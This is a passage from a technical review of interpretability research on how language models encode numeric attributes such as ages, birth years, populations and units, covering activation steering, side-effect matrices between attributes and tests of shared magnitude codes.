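This distance d is 0 if p and q are identical, and 0.35 if p is split evenly between ages 20 and 80 while q has all its probability on 20. The curved path was clearly better than the straight one, though not perfect. Its total deviation over the 50 positions was 5.21, or about 0.10 per position, compared with 13.49, or about 0.27 per position, for the straight path.

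The curve may do better partly because steering along it replaces only 64 components of the activation, while the straight path replaces the entire activation. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison. The curve also uses the averages for all 91 ages, whereas the straight path uses only two.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the distances between ages before any steering. Distance along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with distance along the output curve, while straight-line distance between the activations correlated with it at only 0.36. The low correlation means that activations for distant ages are not reliably far apart in a straight line. The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks, because the distance from 20 to 60 along either curve is the sum of forty one-year steps. If the steps are roughly equal, both distances are roughly proportional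 to the difference in age, even if the activation curve zigzags at random.

In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of output distributions and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting path resembled the activation curve more than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.47 against 0.24 for ages and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters of the alphabet. The curve for ages is therefore a good path through the activations, but apparently not the only one that produces orderly answers.

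### Moving an expected number from 300 to 500

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar problem with a number that the model infers from examples. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution the list was drawn from. They treat these probabilities as the model's belief about the list.

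They then tried to change the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. For the straight push, they took the average final-layer activation for lists with a mean of 700, subtracted the average for lists with a mean of 300, and added half the difference. The mean moved to 500, but the distribution became much wider. When they instead moved along a spline through the averages for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

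The mean alone would not have revealed the failure. An even mixture of two normal distributions centred at 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, also has a mean of 500. But its standard deviation is 224, and numbers around 500 are less likely than numbers around 300 or 700. So a steered model could have the right average while rarely giving an answer near it. Similarly, when the weighted average is used to test output habits, a smooth average does not prove that the probability moves through the intermediate numbers.

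Probes in the same model also showed the curvature. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish lists with means of 300 and 350, then applied it to other pairs of means 50 apart. The probe was less accurate on pairs further from the original, so the direction that separates neighbouring values changes along the scale. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Interpolating between the probes for successive means worked better, but only between about 300 and 500.

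### From sums to remembered facts

These experiments make curvature a credible explanation for some of the jumps in Popper's birth year and Zittau's population, but none of them steers an attribute that the model remembers about an entity. In one task the model calculates an age from two numbers in the question, and in the other it estimates the mean of a list. The experiments also edit activations late in the network, at the token just before the answer. Heinzerling and Inui edited activations around the name, about 30% of the way through the network, where the shape may be different. Modell's steering of years is the closest known attempt at a curved path for dates.

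A clean curve may also depend on tidy prompts. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, collected numbers from ordinary web text and averaged the activations for each order of magnitude in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. A linear probe partly predicted the order of magnitude, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new data. But the averages did not form an orderly curve, and it took four or five principal components to capture 90% of their variation, compared with one for the column of a table.

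Bassi and Tomar propose that clean curves appear when the model can determine the value from the token itself, and messier shapes when it has to infer the value from context. If they are right, birth years that the model has to recall from names may be unlikely to form a smooth curve, though they base the rule on only four tasks.

Fitting a curve to birth years would also be harder. The age task has about ten nearly identical questions for each answer, so their average mostly reflects the age. People born in 1929 differ in profession, nationality and fame, and a sample of 1,000 people would include only a few for each year. Grouping people by decade would reduce the noise but make the steering coarser.

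Replacing components with an average also causes a problem for remembered attributes. In the age task, overwriting the 64 strongest components does little harm because only Bob's age has to come out right. In an activation for Popper, the same components probably also encode his profession and nationality, which the average for people born in 1929 would overwrite. A method for remembered attributes would have to move the activation by the difference between two points on the curve and keep everything about Popper that does not depend on his date of birth.

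## Does steering one attribute move the others?

Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 for a place's population while shifting the model's activations along a birth-year vector, such as the one that changes Popper's stated birth year. They checked whether the stated population changed with the edit weight. Places have no birth year, so an edit specific to birth years should not affect the population. Any change is a side effect, and the pattern of side effects across attributes is evidence about how the model organizes numeric attributes.

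### Three hypotheses

Suppose an activation has three relevant coordinates: a general one that runs from small to large, one for birth years only, and one for populations only. The hypotheses differ in which of these the model uses.

| Hypothesis | Birth year depends on | Population depends on | Effect of a birth-year push on the stated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared magnitude subspace | General coordinate | General coordinate | Rises as steadily as under a population push |
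| Separate subspaces | Birth-year coordinate | Population coordinate | None |
| Mixture | General and birth-year coordinates | General and population coordinates | Rises, but less steadily than under a population push |

If the attributes share one subspace, the model has to get the scale from the question. The same position in that subspace could produce 1960 after "In what year" and 800,000 after "What is the population of".

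Such a subspace could not hold two sizes for one entity at the same time. Butte, Montana, is 1,688 metres above sea level but is a small city, so its activation would need to be at the high end for a question about elevation and at the low end for one about population. This is possible only if the prompt specifies the quantity before the name. Heinzerling and Inui's questions usually do, because they open with phrases like "How high is" and "What is the population of". Their prompts therefore suit the shared hypothesis, and a prompt that starts with the name would be a harder test.

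### The side-effect matrix

Heinzerling and Inui ran the test for every pair of their nine attributes in Llama 2 7B and 13B. The table shows the 13B results. Each row is the attribute whose direction they pushed along, each column is the attribute they asked about, and each number is the mean ρ over 100 entities. The four year attributes come first, then the five place attributes. The bold diagonal shows the effects on the intended attribute.

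| Direction | Birth | Death | Work | Incep. | Area | Elev. | Lat. | Long. | Pop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | **0.84** | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Death year | 0.68 | **0.82** | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Work period start | 0.77 | 0.74 | **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Inception | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
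| Area | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.54** | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Elevation | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.45 | **0.88** | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Latitude | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | **0.76** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Longitude | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.55** | 0.58 |
| Population | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.51 | **0.65** |

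All 72 side effects are positive, and some are larger than the intended effects. Steering along the area direction affects the order of birth years (ρ = 0.73) more strongly than the order of areas (ρ = 0.54). The directions for area, longitude and population each affect most of the other attributes more than their own. The elevation direction is the clearest contrast, with a ρ of 0.88 for elevation and at most 0.62 for any other attribute.

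Because ρ ignores the size of the steps, a side effect of 0.6 could be tiny or huge.

### The averages, published and recomputed

Heinzerling and Inui summarise each matrix by the average of its diagonal entries and the average of all its other entries. The recomputed values below come from the matrices printed in the paper's proceedings version for ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

| | 7B, published | 7B, recomputed | 13B, published | 13B, recomputed |
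|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended attribute | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Other attributes | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Heinzerling and Inui suggest, based on the published averages, that attributes in the 7B model share a subspace encoding generic ranges from small to large, while the 13B model has a mixture of generic and attribute-specific subspaces. They call this explanation plausible but say it needs more testing.

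The printed matrices hardly support a contrast between the two models. The published diagonal average for 13B, 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.07, cannot be right for the nine values in the figure, because two are around 0.55 and none exceeds 0.90. The published standard deviation of the side effects is also too large, at 0.18 instead of 0.11. The text and the figure may describe different runs. If the figure is right, the difference between intended and side effects is 0.16 in the larger model and 0.13 in the smaller one, and two thirds of that small gap comes from inception and elevation.

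On these numbers, both models appear to use a mix of shared and separate subspaces for the attributes. Side effects would be near zero if the subspaces were fully separate, and diagonal and off-diagonal effects would not differ if the attributes fully shared one subspace. But a small difference could also arise without attribute-specific subspaces, because PLS fitted each direction on one question and one kind of entity, and a direction may work best on activations like those it was fitted on.

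Results for single pairs of attributes are too erratic to settle the argument, although the pair from the start of this section seems to support Heinzerling and Inui's reading. Steering along the birth-year direction orders populations with a ρ of 0.70 in the 7B model, slightly better than steering along the population direction does, but with a ρ of only 0.36 in the 13B model. When steering along the death-year direction, the ρ for populations instead rises from 0.46 in the 7B model to 0.63 in the 13B model.

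### From people to places and back

Four of the nine attributes are years (birth, death, work period start and inception) and five describe places. Averaging the side effects within and between these groups gives more stable estimates.

| Direction | Attribute asked about | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Another year | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Place | Another place attribute | 0.51 | 0.55 |
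| Year | Place attribute | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Place | Year | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The order is the same in both models, and years seem to change easily whatever the steering direction. In the 13B model, the average side effect is 0.66 on birth years, compared with 0.48 on longitudes and 0.49 on populations. This may be because the model can state almost any year but tends to give familiar figures for populations, which creates ties that lower ρ.

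However, the axis labels may be reversed. The caption of the 13B matrix gives a ρ of 0.68 for the effect of a birth-year push on stated death years, but the matrix shows 0.66 for that pair and 0.68 for the effect of a death-year push on birth years. Either the caption or the axis labels must be reversed. If the labels are wrong, the year directions strongly affect every attribute, rather than years being easily moved by other directions. The effect of a birth-year push on populations would then be 0.71 in the 7B model and 0.76 in the 13B model, which removes the apparent contrast between them. Claims about one attribute's effect on another are therefore unreliable. The diagonal, the overall averages and the first two rows of the table above do not depend on the labels.

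Averages over both orders of a pair don't depend on them either, and they allow a comparison between kinds of entity. Birth, death and work period start belong to people, while inception belongs to things that somebody founded, such as organisations. In the 13B model, the average side effect is:

- 0.70 between two attributes of people
- 0.55 between two attributes of places
- 0.56 between an attribute of people and one of places
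- 0.64 between inception and an attribute of people
- 0.56 between inception and an attribute of places.

A direction fitted on people transfers to places about as well as a direction fitted on a different attribute of places. This is the best evidence in the matrix that the directions have something shared across attributes and kinds of entity. The result would be hard to explain if each attribute, or each kind of entity, had its own subspace.

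Gurnee and Tegmark also searched Llama 2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes for place or time. The activity of these neurons followed the true locations or dates for every type of entity in their data, which they take as evidence that the model has a unified representation of place and another of time. But this result concerns a single attribute across different types of entity, so it doesn't show that different attributes, such as date and elevation, share any part of their representation.

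### Signed, absolute or best of several

The strength of the evidence from the positive side effects depends on how Heinzerling and Inui computed ρ, which they only partly explain. Their formula is the ordinary correlation between edit weight and stated number, so ρ can be negative. In the published example, Popper's years tend to rise with α along all six components, so those six scores are positive without taking absolute values. But Heinzerling and Inui do not state whether they took absolute values before averaging over 100 entities, or whether the matrix uses one component or the best of several.

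If the matrix contains absolute values of ρ, averages of 0.53 and 0.57 could come from directions that have nothing to do with magnitude. Suppose a push in an arbitrary direction changes each town's stated population once, halfway through the 80 edit weights. The absolute value of ρ is then 0.87 for every town. If the population rises for half of the towns and falls for the other half, the signed values average 0, but the absolute values still average 0.87. If the change comes later and affects only the last eight weights, the absolute value is still 0.52.

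Picking the best of several components could have a similar effect. If six scores were drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the highest would be 0.71 on average. Picking the best component separately for each entity would therefore make pure noise look like a strong side effect. The scores would be inflated much less if one component were chosen for all 100 entities.

By contrast, if the values are signed and come from a fixed component, 72 positive side effects out of 72 in each of two models would be strong evidence that the directions share a common element. Directions without one should lower other attributes as often as they raise them.

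Elevation and population would be a good pair to check because, as Heinzerling and Inui note in the preprint, higher places tend to have smaller populations. If the model reflects this relationship, steering a town's elevation up should lower the population it states. The reported values are 0.51 for the elevation direction's effect on population and 0.67 for the reverse. If these values are signed, steering raises both quantities against the real-world trend, as a general magnitude direction would, but absolute values could hide a decrease in the attribute that wasn't steered. The code is public, so rerunning this pair and keeping the signs would do much to show which is happening.

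### Other explanations for the side effects

Some attributes are connected in the real world. If Popper had been born in 1957, he would presumably have died later too, so it makes sense for a model to move both dates. Heinzerling and Inui give this as a reason for caution, along with the link between latitude and population, which exists because more people live in the northern hemisphere. Such connections may explain why attributes of people affect each other more than other pairs do. They can't easily explain the value of 0.56 between people and places, because no entity has both a birth year and an elevation.

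Steering one attribute could still move another indirectly, because a direction can also capture other properties that correlate with its target in the sample. If later-born people and more populous places both tended to have English names, both directions would contain a component for English names, so they would overlap even without a general code for magnitude. Steering a town along the birth-year direction would then shift its representation toward English names, and the model might give a higher population as a result.

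Crowding is another possible cause of overlap. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of them must overlap, even if they are logically independent. For example, if three independent concepts lie in a plane, at least two of them cannot be perpendicular, so steering one of these two also changes the other.

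How much steering one attribute moves another depends on the angle between their directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steered language models towards individual words and found that the dot products between the words' vectors predicted the full pattern of side effects. If two vectors of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, for instance, a push of size 1 along one moves the activation by 0.5 along the other.

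Crowding makes some overlap inevitable but doesn't explain why these nine attributes overlap so much. In Llama 2 13B, nine directions need only nine of the 5,120 dimensions to avoid overlapping. The usable space is smaller, since Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues found that only 120 of the 4,096 principal components in one layer of Llama 2 7B clearly covaried with birth year. But even in 120 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of only about 0.09. Crowding also doesn't explain why the overlaps are positive, so if the scores are signed, it probably doesn't explain the matrix as a whole.

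Gao and colleagues add that the effect of steering can depend on the mix of other concepts in each activation, and nobody can recover that mix from the steering vector alone. They tested this account on 100 concepts in several models. If it also holds for numeric attributes, the same push along a birth-year direction could raise the stated population of one town and lower that of another. An average over 100 towns would hide these opposite effects, so the spread across entities is worth reporting.

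General disturbance is the hardest explanation to assess, because the experiment has no random directions to compare with. *SharedSAE* (2026) included such a comparison when it steered four models along 12 labelled features. Adding random vectors of matched size kept results within 0.04 of the unsteered baseline at every strength. Without a similar comparison for numeric attributes, we can't tell how much of a side effect of 0.57 is specific to the direction.

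### Latitude and longitude

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, whose attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The paper applies the benchmark to Llama 2 7B.

One test replaces part of the activation for one city with the corresponding part for another. For example, if the part is supposed to hold the continent, copying it from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The Cause score is the share of questions about the intended attribute for which the answer changes to Tokyo's. The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer remains that of Paris. The overall score is their average. Replacing the entire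 activation with Tokyo's would ideally give 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, or 50% overall, but in practice it scored about 40%.

Distributed alignment search, which finds directions by trial, reached 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new prompts. Huang and colleagues extended it to penalise changes in the other attributes during the search, which raised the scores to 60.1% and 65.6%. Heinzerling and Inui suggest a similar approach in their preprint, adding a penalty for side effects to their regression to find more specific directions.

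Even with the penalty, latitude and longitude stayed entangled. Huang and colleagues chose this pair because the two are only weakly correlated but have the same kind of answer. Country and language were also hard to separate, but language and continent did separate. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that used labelled data, so the cause is probably the model or the data, not a particular method.

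This result is better explained by the model storing a location as a whole than by a shared magnitude subspace. The swap brings in information about Tokyo, which has both a latitude and a longitude. If the model stores Tokyo's location as, for example, "in Japan", changing the latitude will also change the longitude. A shared scale from small to large would instead make longitude rise when latitude is pushed up. The swap and the matrix evidently measure different kinds of entanglement, since this effect is unremarkable for latitude and longitude in the matrix. Averaged over both orders, it is 0.47 in the 7B model and 0.46 in the 13B model, below the average for all side effects in each.

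The depth of the edit also seems to matter. On the benchmark, the Iso score for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32, and the best overall score came at layer 16. Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations around layer 10 of the same model, where attributes may not yet have separated. In their search, birth-year pushes at the name still worked well at 60% of the depth, with a correlation of 0.94. Repeating the matrix at half depth would show whether the side effects shrink while the intended effects remain.

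### A hundred years or a hundred metres?

Heinzerling and Inui ask how changes in different attributes would correspond if the attributes share a scale. A change of 100 years in a birth year might correspond to a change of 100 metres in elevation, which they call an absolute shift, or to a comparably large change, such as 1,000 metres, which they call a shift relative to the attribute's typical range.

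The colour scales in their plots have marks at 1832 and 1962 for birth years, at 30 and 493 metres for elevations, and at 19,135 and 867,305 for populations. These marks seem to fall at the same ranks within each sample, so they can serve as typical low and high values. The table shows what a push that moves a birth year from 1832 to 1962 would do to a low elevation and a small population. The last row covers a third possibility, that the push multiplies every quantity by the same factor.

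| Kind of shift | Birth year | Elevation | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 1832 | 30 m | 19,135 |
| Absolute (add 130) | 1962 | 160 m | 19,265 |
| Relative to the typical range | 1962 | 493 m | 867,305 |
| Same factor (multiply by 1.07) | 1962 | 32 m | 20,493 |

The third possibility is worth including because Yuchi and colleagues found that activations for written numbers follow the numbers' logarithms fairly closely. On a logarithmic scale, equal pushes multiply the number by equal factors. This possibility is less natural for remembered attributes such as years, because the factor between two years depends on where the calendar starts.

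No one has measured this directly. The matrix contains only ρ, which would be the same for all three kinds of shift if the model output exact numbers. But it outputs round ones, such as 25,000 and 40,000 for Zittau, and adding 130 people would not change the rounded figure. An absolute shift should therefore have almost no visible effect on populations, but the average ρ for year directions on populations is about 0.5 in both models. This is evidence against an absolute shift, provided the scores are signed and do not come from general disturbance.

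A direct test would push activations along one direction by a fixed amount, measure the change in each attribute, and divide that change by the attribute's spread. To keep the pushes comparable, each could be a fixed fraction of the activation's length, as in the audit by Wu and colleagues.

### Deciding between the hypotheses

One seemingly simple test is to measure the angle between the birth-year and population directions. If each direction mixes a general component with one specific to its attribute, the two vectors might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), with coordinates ordered as general, birth year, population. Their cosine is 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. The angle would be near 0 degrees if both attributes used the same one-dimensional subspace, and near 90 degrees if they used separate subspaces.

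The angle between two attributes' probe directions depends heavily on how the probes are fitted. In the birth-decade experiment by Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues, the unrestricted probe was 84.7 degrees away from the direction that distributed alignment search found most effective for changing the answer. Suppose two attributes share the same effective direction, each probe misses it by 84.7 degrees, and their errors are unrelated. The probes would then be 89.5 degrees apart, which would look like strong evidence that the attributes use separate subspaces. The ridge probe in that experiment missed by only 26.3 degrees. Under the same assumptions, two probes with that error would be about 37 degrees apart, so the overlap would be visible. An angle is worth reporting only when both directions have been shown to change the answer, and when it appears alongside the angles between directions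 fitted to shuffled targets.

The second part of the test repeats the side-effect matrix with signed scores, one fixed component per attribute, and many random directions of matched size. The results should include changes in years, metres and people as well as ρ. If steering birth year raises populations no more reliably than steering along random directions does, then birth-year steering does not transfer to population.

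The most informative test is to remove the component that the directions share and steer with what remains, which in the example is (0, 0.6, 0) for birth years and (0, 0, 0.6) for populations. Under the mixture hypothesis, steering along the birth-year remainder should still change birth years but no longer change populations, while steering along the shared component should change both. If the attributes fully share a subspace, the remainders should have no effect. If their subspaces are separate, there should be little to remove.

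*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the directions used to steer different attributes. It first extracts the dominant directions that all attributes share. It then takes one attribute at a time, subtracts the shared part and everything already assigned to earlier attributes, and keeps the strongest directions of what remains. The result depends on the order, because a later attribute can lose directions to an earlier one. A test of the hypotheses would be safer if it tried several orders.

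Perpendicular directions also prevent one edit from changing the position set by another. Suppose an experimenter sets an activation's position along the birth-year vector in the example to 1 and then its position along the population vector to 0. The second edit reduces the position along the birth-year vector to 0.59. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of overwriting and proves that it disappears when the steering directions are perpendicular. The proof covers only positions in activation space. Later layers can still mix the attributes, so the experimenter has to check the model's answers to see whether the separation worked.

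Removing the common part doesn't show that it encodes magnitude, because it could be the component for English names from the earlier example. A stricter test would compute the common part from eight attributes and push along it while asking about the ninth. If the common part is a general scale, this should raise the ninth attribute whichever one is left out, whereas a quirk of the samples should fail for some of them. Running the same test on prompts that give the name before the question would show whether the scale exists before the prompt specifies which attribute to report.

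Nobody seems to have run this combination of tests or repeated the nine-by-nine matrix on a newer model. Heinzerling and Inui also steered Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, but published side effects only for the two Llama 2 models. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested three newer models, but steered along each attribute's direction only in questions about that attribute. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, reuses the cities from RAVEL but keeps only country, continent and language. RAVEL has suitable data for at least one further test, since it lists the birth and award years of 928 Nobel laureates.

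## Do numerals, durations and distances share one magnitude code?

The side effects between remembered attributes suggest that the attributes share something inside the model, but don't show what it is. Quantities written in the prompt, such as "7", "2 minutes" or "110 cm", are easier to study because the experimenter chooses the number, the unit and the wording. Several studies have used them to measure sharing directly, though their definitions of sharing vary.

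### Three senses of "shared"

Suppose a model has to represent both lengths and durations. They could share a code in three ways.

- **Same direction.** Greater lengths and greater durations both lie further along one vector, so a push along it increases both.
- **Same arrangement.** Lengths lie along one vector and durations along another, but a linear map turns one set of points into the other. If lengths use the first coordinate and durations the second, swapping the coordinates is such a map. A push along the vector for lengths leaves the durations where they are.
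- **Same later computation.** Lengths and durations lie along different vectors, but the same neurons in a later layer read both. If a neuron adds the two coordinates, a push along either vector changes its activity.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found a clear case of a shared later computation. When Qwen2.5 7B is asked for the larger of 60 and 10, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The copy lies along a new direction, nearly perpendicular to the one for the second number's size. Twelve neurons in two layers then compare the two sizes. Freezing these neurons greatly weakened the effect of swapping in a different number.

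The separate directions are useful for comparing the two numbers. If the model added both along one direction, 60 and 10 would give the same total as 10 and 60, and later layers could not determine from that total whether the first or second number was larger.

### The numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, asked whether models encode a number the same way when it serves different purposes. For each task they wrote five sentences and filled in the numbers 1 to 9. The tasks include counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison ("A number bigger than two is three"), arithmetic ("Zero added to three gives three") and ordering ("The number after two is three"). They recorded the activation at the number's position in the text, from the layer 75% of the way up the model. Unless noted, the results below are for Qwen2.5-Math,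 a model with extra training on mathematical text.

Their first measure, subspace overlap, takes the main principal components of task A and asks how much of task B's variation lies within them:

overlap = (variance of B within A's top k components) / (total variance of B)

Their other measure is canonical correlation. It picks one direction for task A and one for task B so that the numbers' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible:

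ρ₁ = max corr(Aw, Bv)

Here the rows of A and B are the activations for the two tasks, and w and v are the two directions. The procedure then finds further pairs of directions, such that the activations' positions along them are uncorrelated with their positions along the earlier ones, and averages all the correlations to give the final score.

Here is an example with three numbers and two coordinates.

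| Number | Counting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

Counting uses only the first coordinate. The comparison activations have a sum of squares of 2 along that coordinate and 20 in total, so the overlap is 0.1. But the numbers are in the same order with the same even spacing in both tasks, so the canonical correlation is 1.

Hu and colleagues found that overlap in the model was typically below 0.2, while canonical correlations were mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as naming the next number and naming the previous one, whose overlap was 0.36 to 0.42. Sentences about whether a number is even or prime had lower correlations with the other tasks.

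If each task uses a single direction, the overlap is the square of the cosine between the two directions. An overlap of 0.2 then corresponds to a cosine of about 0.45, so steering along one direction also moves the activation noticeably along the other.

The low overlap may also come partly from the wording. Hu and colleagues calculated it from individual sentences, so the variance includes differences between the five sentences as well as between the numbers. If half of task B's variance comes from wording that task A lacks, the overlap can't exceed 0.5, even if both tasks encode numbers along the same direction. The sentences for "after" and "before" are nearly identical, which could explain their higher overlap.

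The high correlations also need caution, because nine numbers are easy to align. After subtracting their mean, nine points span at most eight dimensions. If they span all eight in both tasks, a linear map can match one set exactly to the other, and every canonical correlation is 1, even when the numbers in one task are in random order. Using five sentences per number gives 45 activations per task and makes a perfect match harder, but unrelated data with n components would still give an average squared correlation of about n/44, which is a typical correlation of 0.67 for 20 components. Hu and colleagues report no chance level for this measure.

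They do report a shuffled baseline for Procrustes analysis, a stricter comparison that allows only shifting, rotating and uniform scaling. Across all the models they tested, the mismatch left after the best fit averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. This is better evidence for a common arrangement, but the same tokens, such as "3", enter the model in every task, so some of the similarity may come from the input itself.

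### Water, temperatures and sizes

A harder test compares words and numerals that share no tokens. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared 18 expressions for states of water, such as "ice" and "boiling water", with numeric temperatures. They built a vector for each concept by averaging activations on texts about it and subtracting the average for other texts. The texts about water contained no numeric temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

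They then studied moves, where a move is the difference between two vectors of the same kind. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured how similar each pair of water moves was and checked whether the corresponding temperature moves were similar too. In Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. Shuffled labels still gave 0.31 on average, because two moves with a common endpoint resemble each other under any labelling.

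Water and temperatures share an arrangement but not a direction. A water move and its temperature counterpart had an average cosine of only 0.07. Even the temperature moves had an average cosine of just 0.24 with one another, so there was no single "warmer" direction for numerals. Cowley and colleagues also found a shared arrangement with different directions for words of size ("microscopic" to "colossal") and importance ("trivial" to "momentous"), and they replicated their main results in two models with 32 billion parameters.

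They did not test whether the models use the common arrangement. Many of the temperature vectors also steered poorly. At the layer with these results, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored at least 0.5 out of 2. But noisy vectors would normally weaken the agreement rather than create it, so this is not a strong reason to doubt the correlation of 0.62.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The items in each set were roughly in order along one of that set's principal components, with a correlation of 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. But the sets occupied separate subspaces, and no single direction seemed to encode order in general.

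Bassi and Tomar looked instead for network components shared across four tasks, which involved the order of magnitude of a number, the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code and the position in a table. For each task, they listed the 20 attention heads that most rearranged the distances between values. Any two lists shared zero to eight heads, and no head was on all four. In Gemma 2 2B, a few learned features ranked highly for several tasks, but these mainly detected a value of zero. They seem to mark where a structure begins rather than how large something is.

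### "120 seconds" and "2 minutes"

A measurement combines a number with a unit, so a code for its physical size has to reflect both. Cacioli tested this with 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both sets had roughly logarithmic spacing, as the numerals did. But activations for different amounts in the same unit were more alike than activations for the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes".

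The units may cause much of the logarithmic spacing. Cacioli wrote each amount in a natural unit, so short durations were in seconds and long ones in larger units. A model that only placed the words "second", "minute", "hour" and "day" in order would produce something close to a logarithmic scale. He also fitted the spacing separately for numerals, durations and distances, so similar spacing does not show that the three lie along the same direction.

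The distance between "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" doesn't rule out a common direction for durations. In a three-dimensional representation, the first coordinate could hold the logarithm of the duration while the other two mark the unit. The two phrases would then have the same first coordinate and differ only in the other two.

| Expression | Activation |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | (1.5, 10, 0) |
| 120 seconds | (2.1, 10, 0) |
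| 2 minutes | (2.1, 0, 10) |

"120 seconds" is much closer to "30 seconds" than to "2 minutes", but the first coordinate gives the correct duration for all three. Cacioli's check compares whole activations, so it can't detect such a coordinate.

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, provide some evidence that a common direction exists. They trained probes to distinguish short from long time horizons in planning scenarios, then measured where ten horizons, from one day to 500 years, fell along the probes' directions. In seven models, the positions followed the logarithm of the duration with an average R² between 0.91 and 0.95, so one direction can order durations from days to centuries. But with only ten horizons over such a wide range, the words for the units could again explain much of this result, and Gupta and Shenk did not check whether equal durations in different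 units had the same position.

Cacioli's models also did no better than guessing when comparing durations or distances, with 47% to 50% of answers correct. He suggests that they failed to convert between units. He had planned to repeat the tests with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if the activations depended on the unit, but he did not. The poor accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models are unable to compare durations in the same unit.

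### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, examined how models combine numbers and units when they compare lengths and masses. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

| log₁₀ of | 110 cm | 1.2 m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
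| Number | 2.04 | 0.08 | 1.96 |
| Unit, in metres | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Overall size | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

A model could add up each column to get the size of each quantity and then compare the two sizes. Or it could compare the numbers and the units separately, as in the last column, and then add the two differences. Both routes give −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger. Because both lead to the same correct answer, we can only tell which one a model uses by looking at its errors or by intervening.

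Qwen3 4B was always right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but its accuracy fell to 75% to 79% when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. Sasaki and colleagues used regressions to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer in these close comparisons. Using only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit gave an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.04 for the overall sizes and 0.06 for the exact differences between the numbers and between the units. The model therefore seems to rely on rough cues.

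Part of this contrast comes from choosing close comparisons, where the overall sizes barely differ and so can't predict much. Across all comparisons, the rough cues gave an R² of 0.82, and the overall sizes gave 0.69.

For the interventions, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that finds directions by trial. In the activation at the end of the second quantity, they looked for two 512-dimensional subspaces, one for the number difference and one for the unit difference. They then replaced the part of the activation in each subspace with the corresponding part from a different prompt. For example, if one prompt supplies a number difference of 2 and the other a unit difference of −3, the total is −1, so the model should choose the second quantity in the original question.

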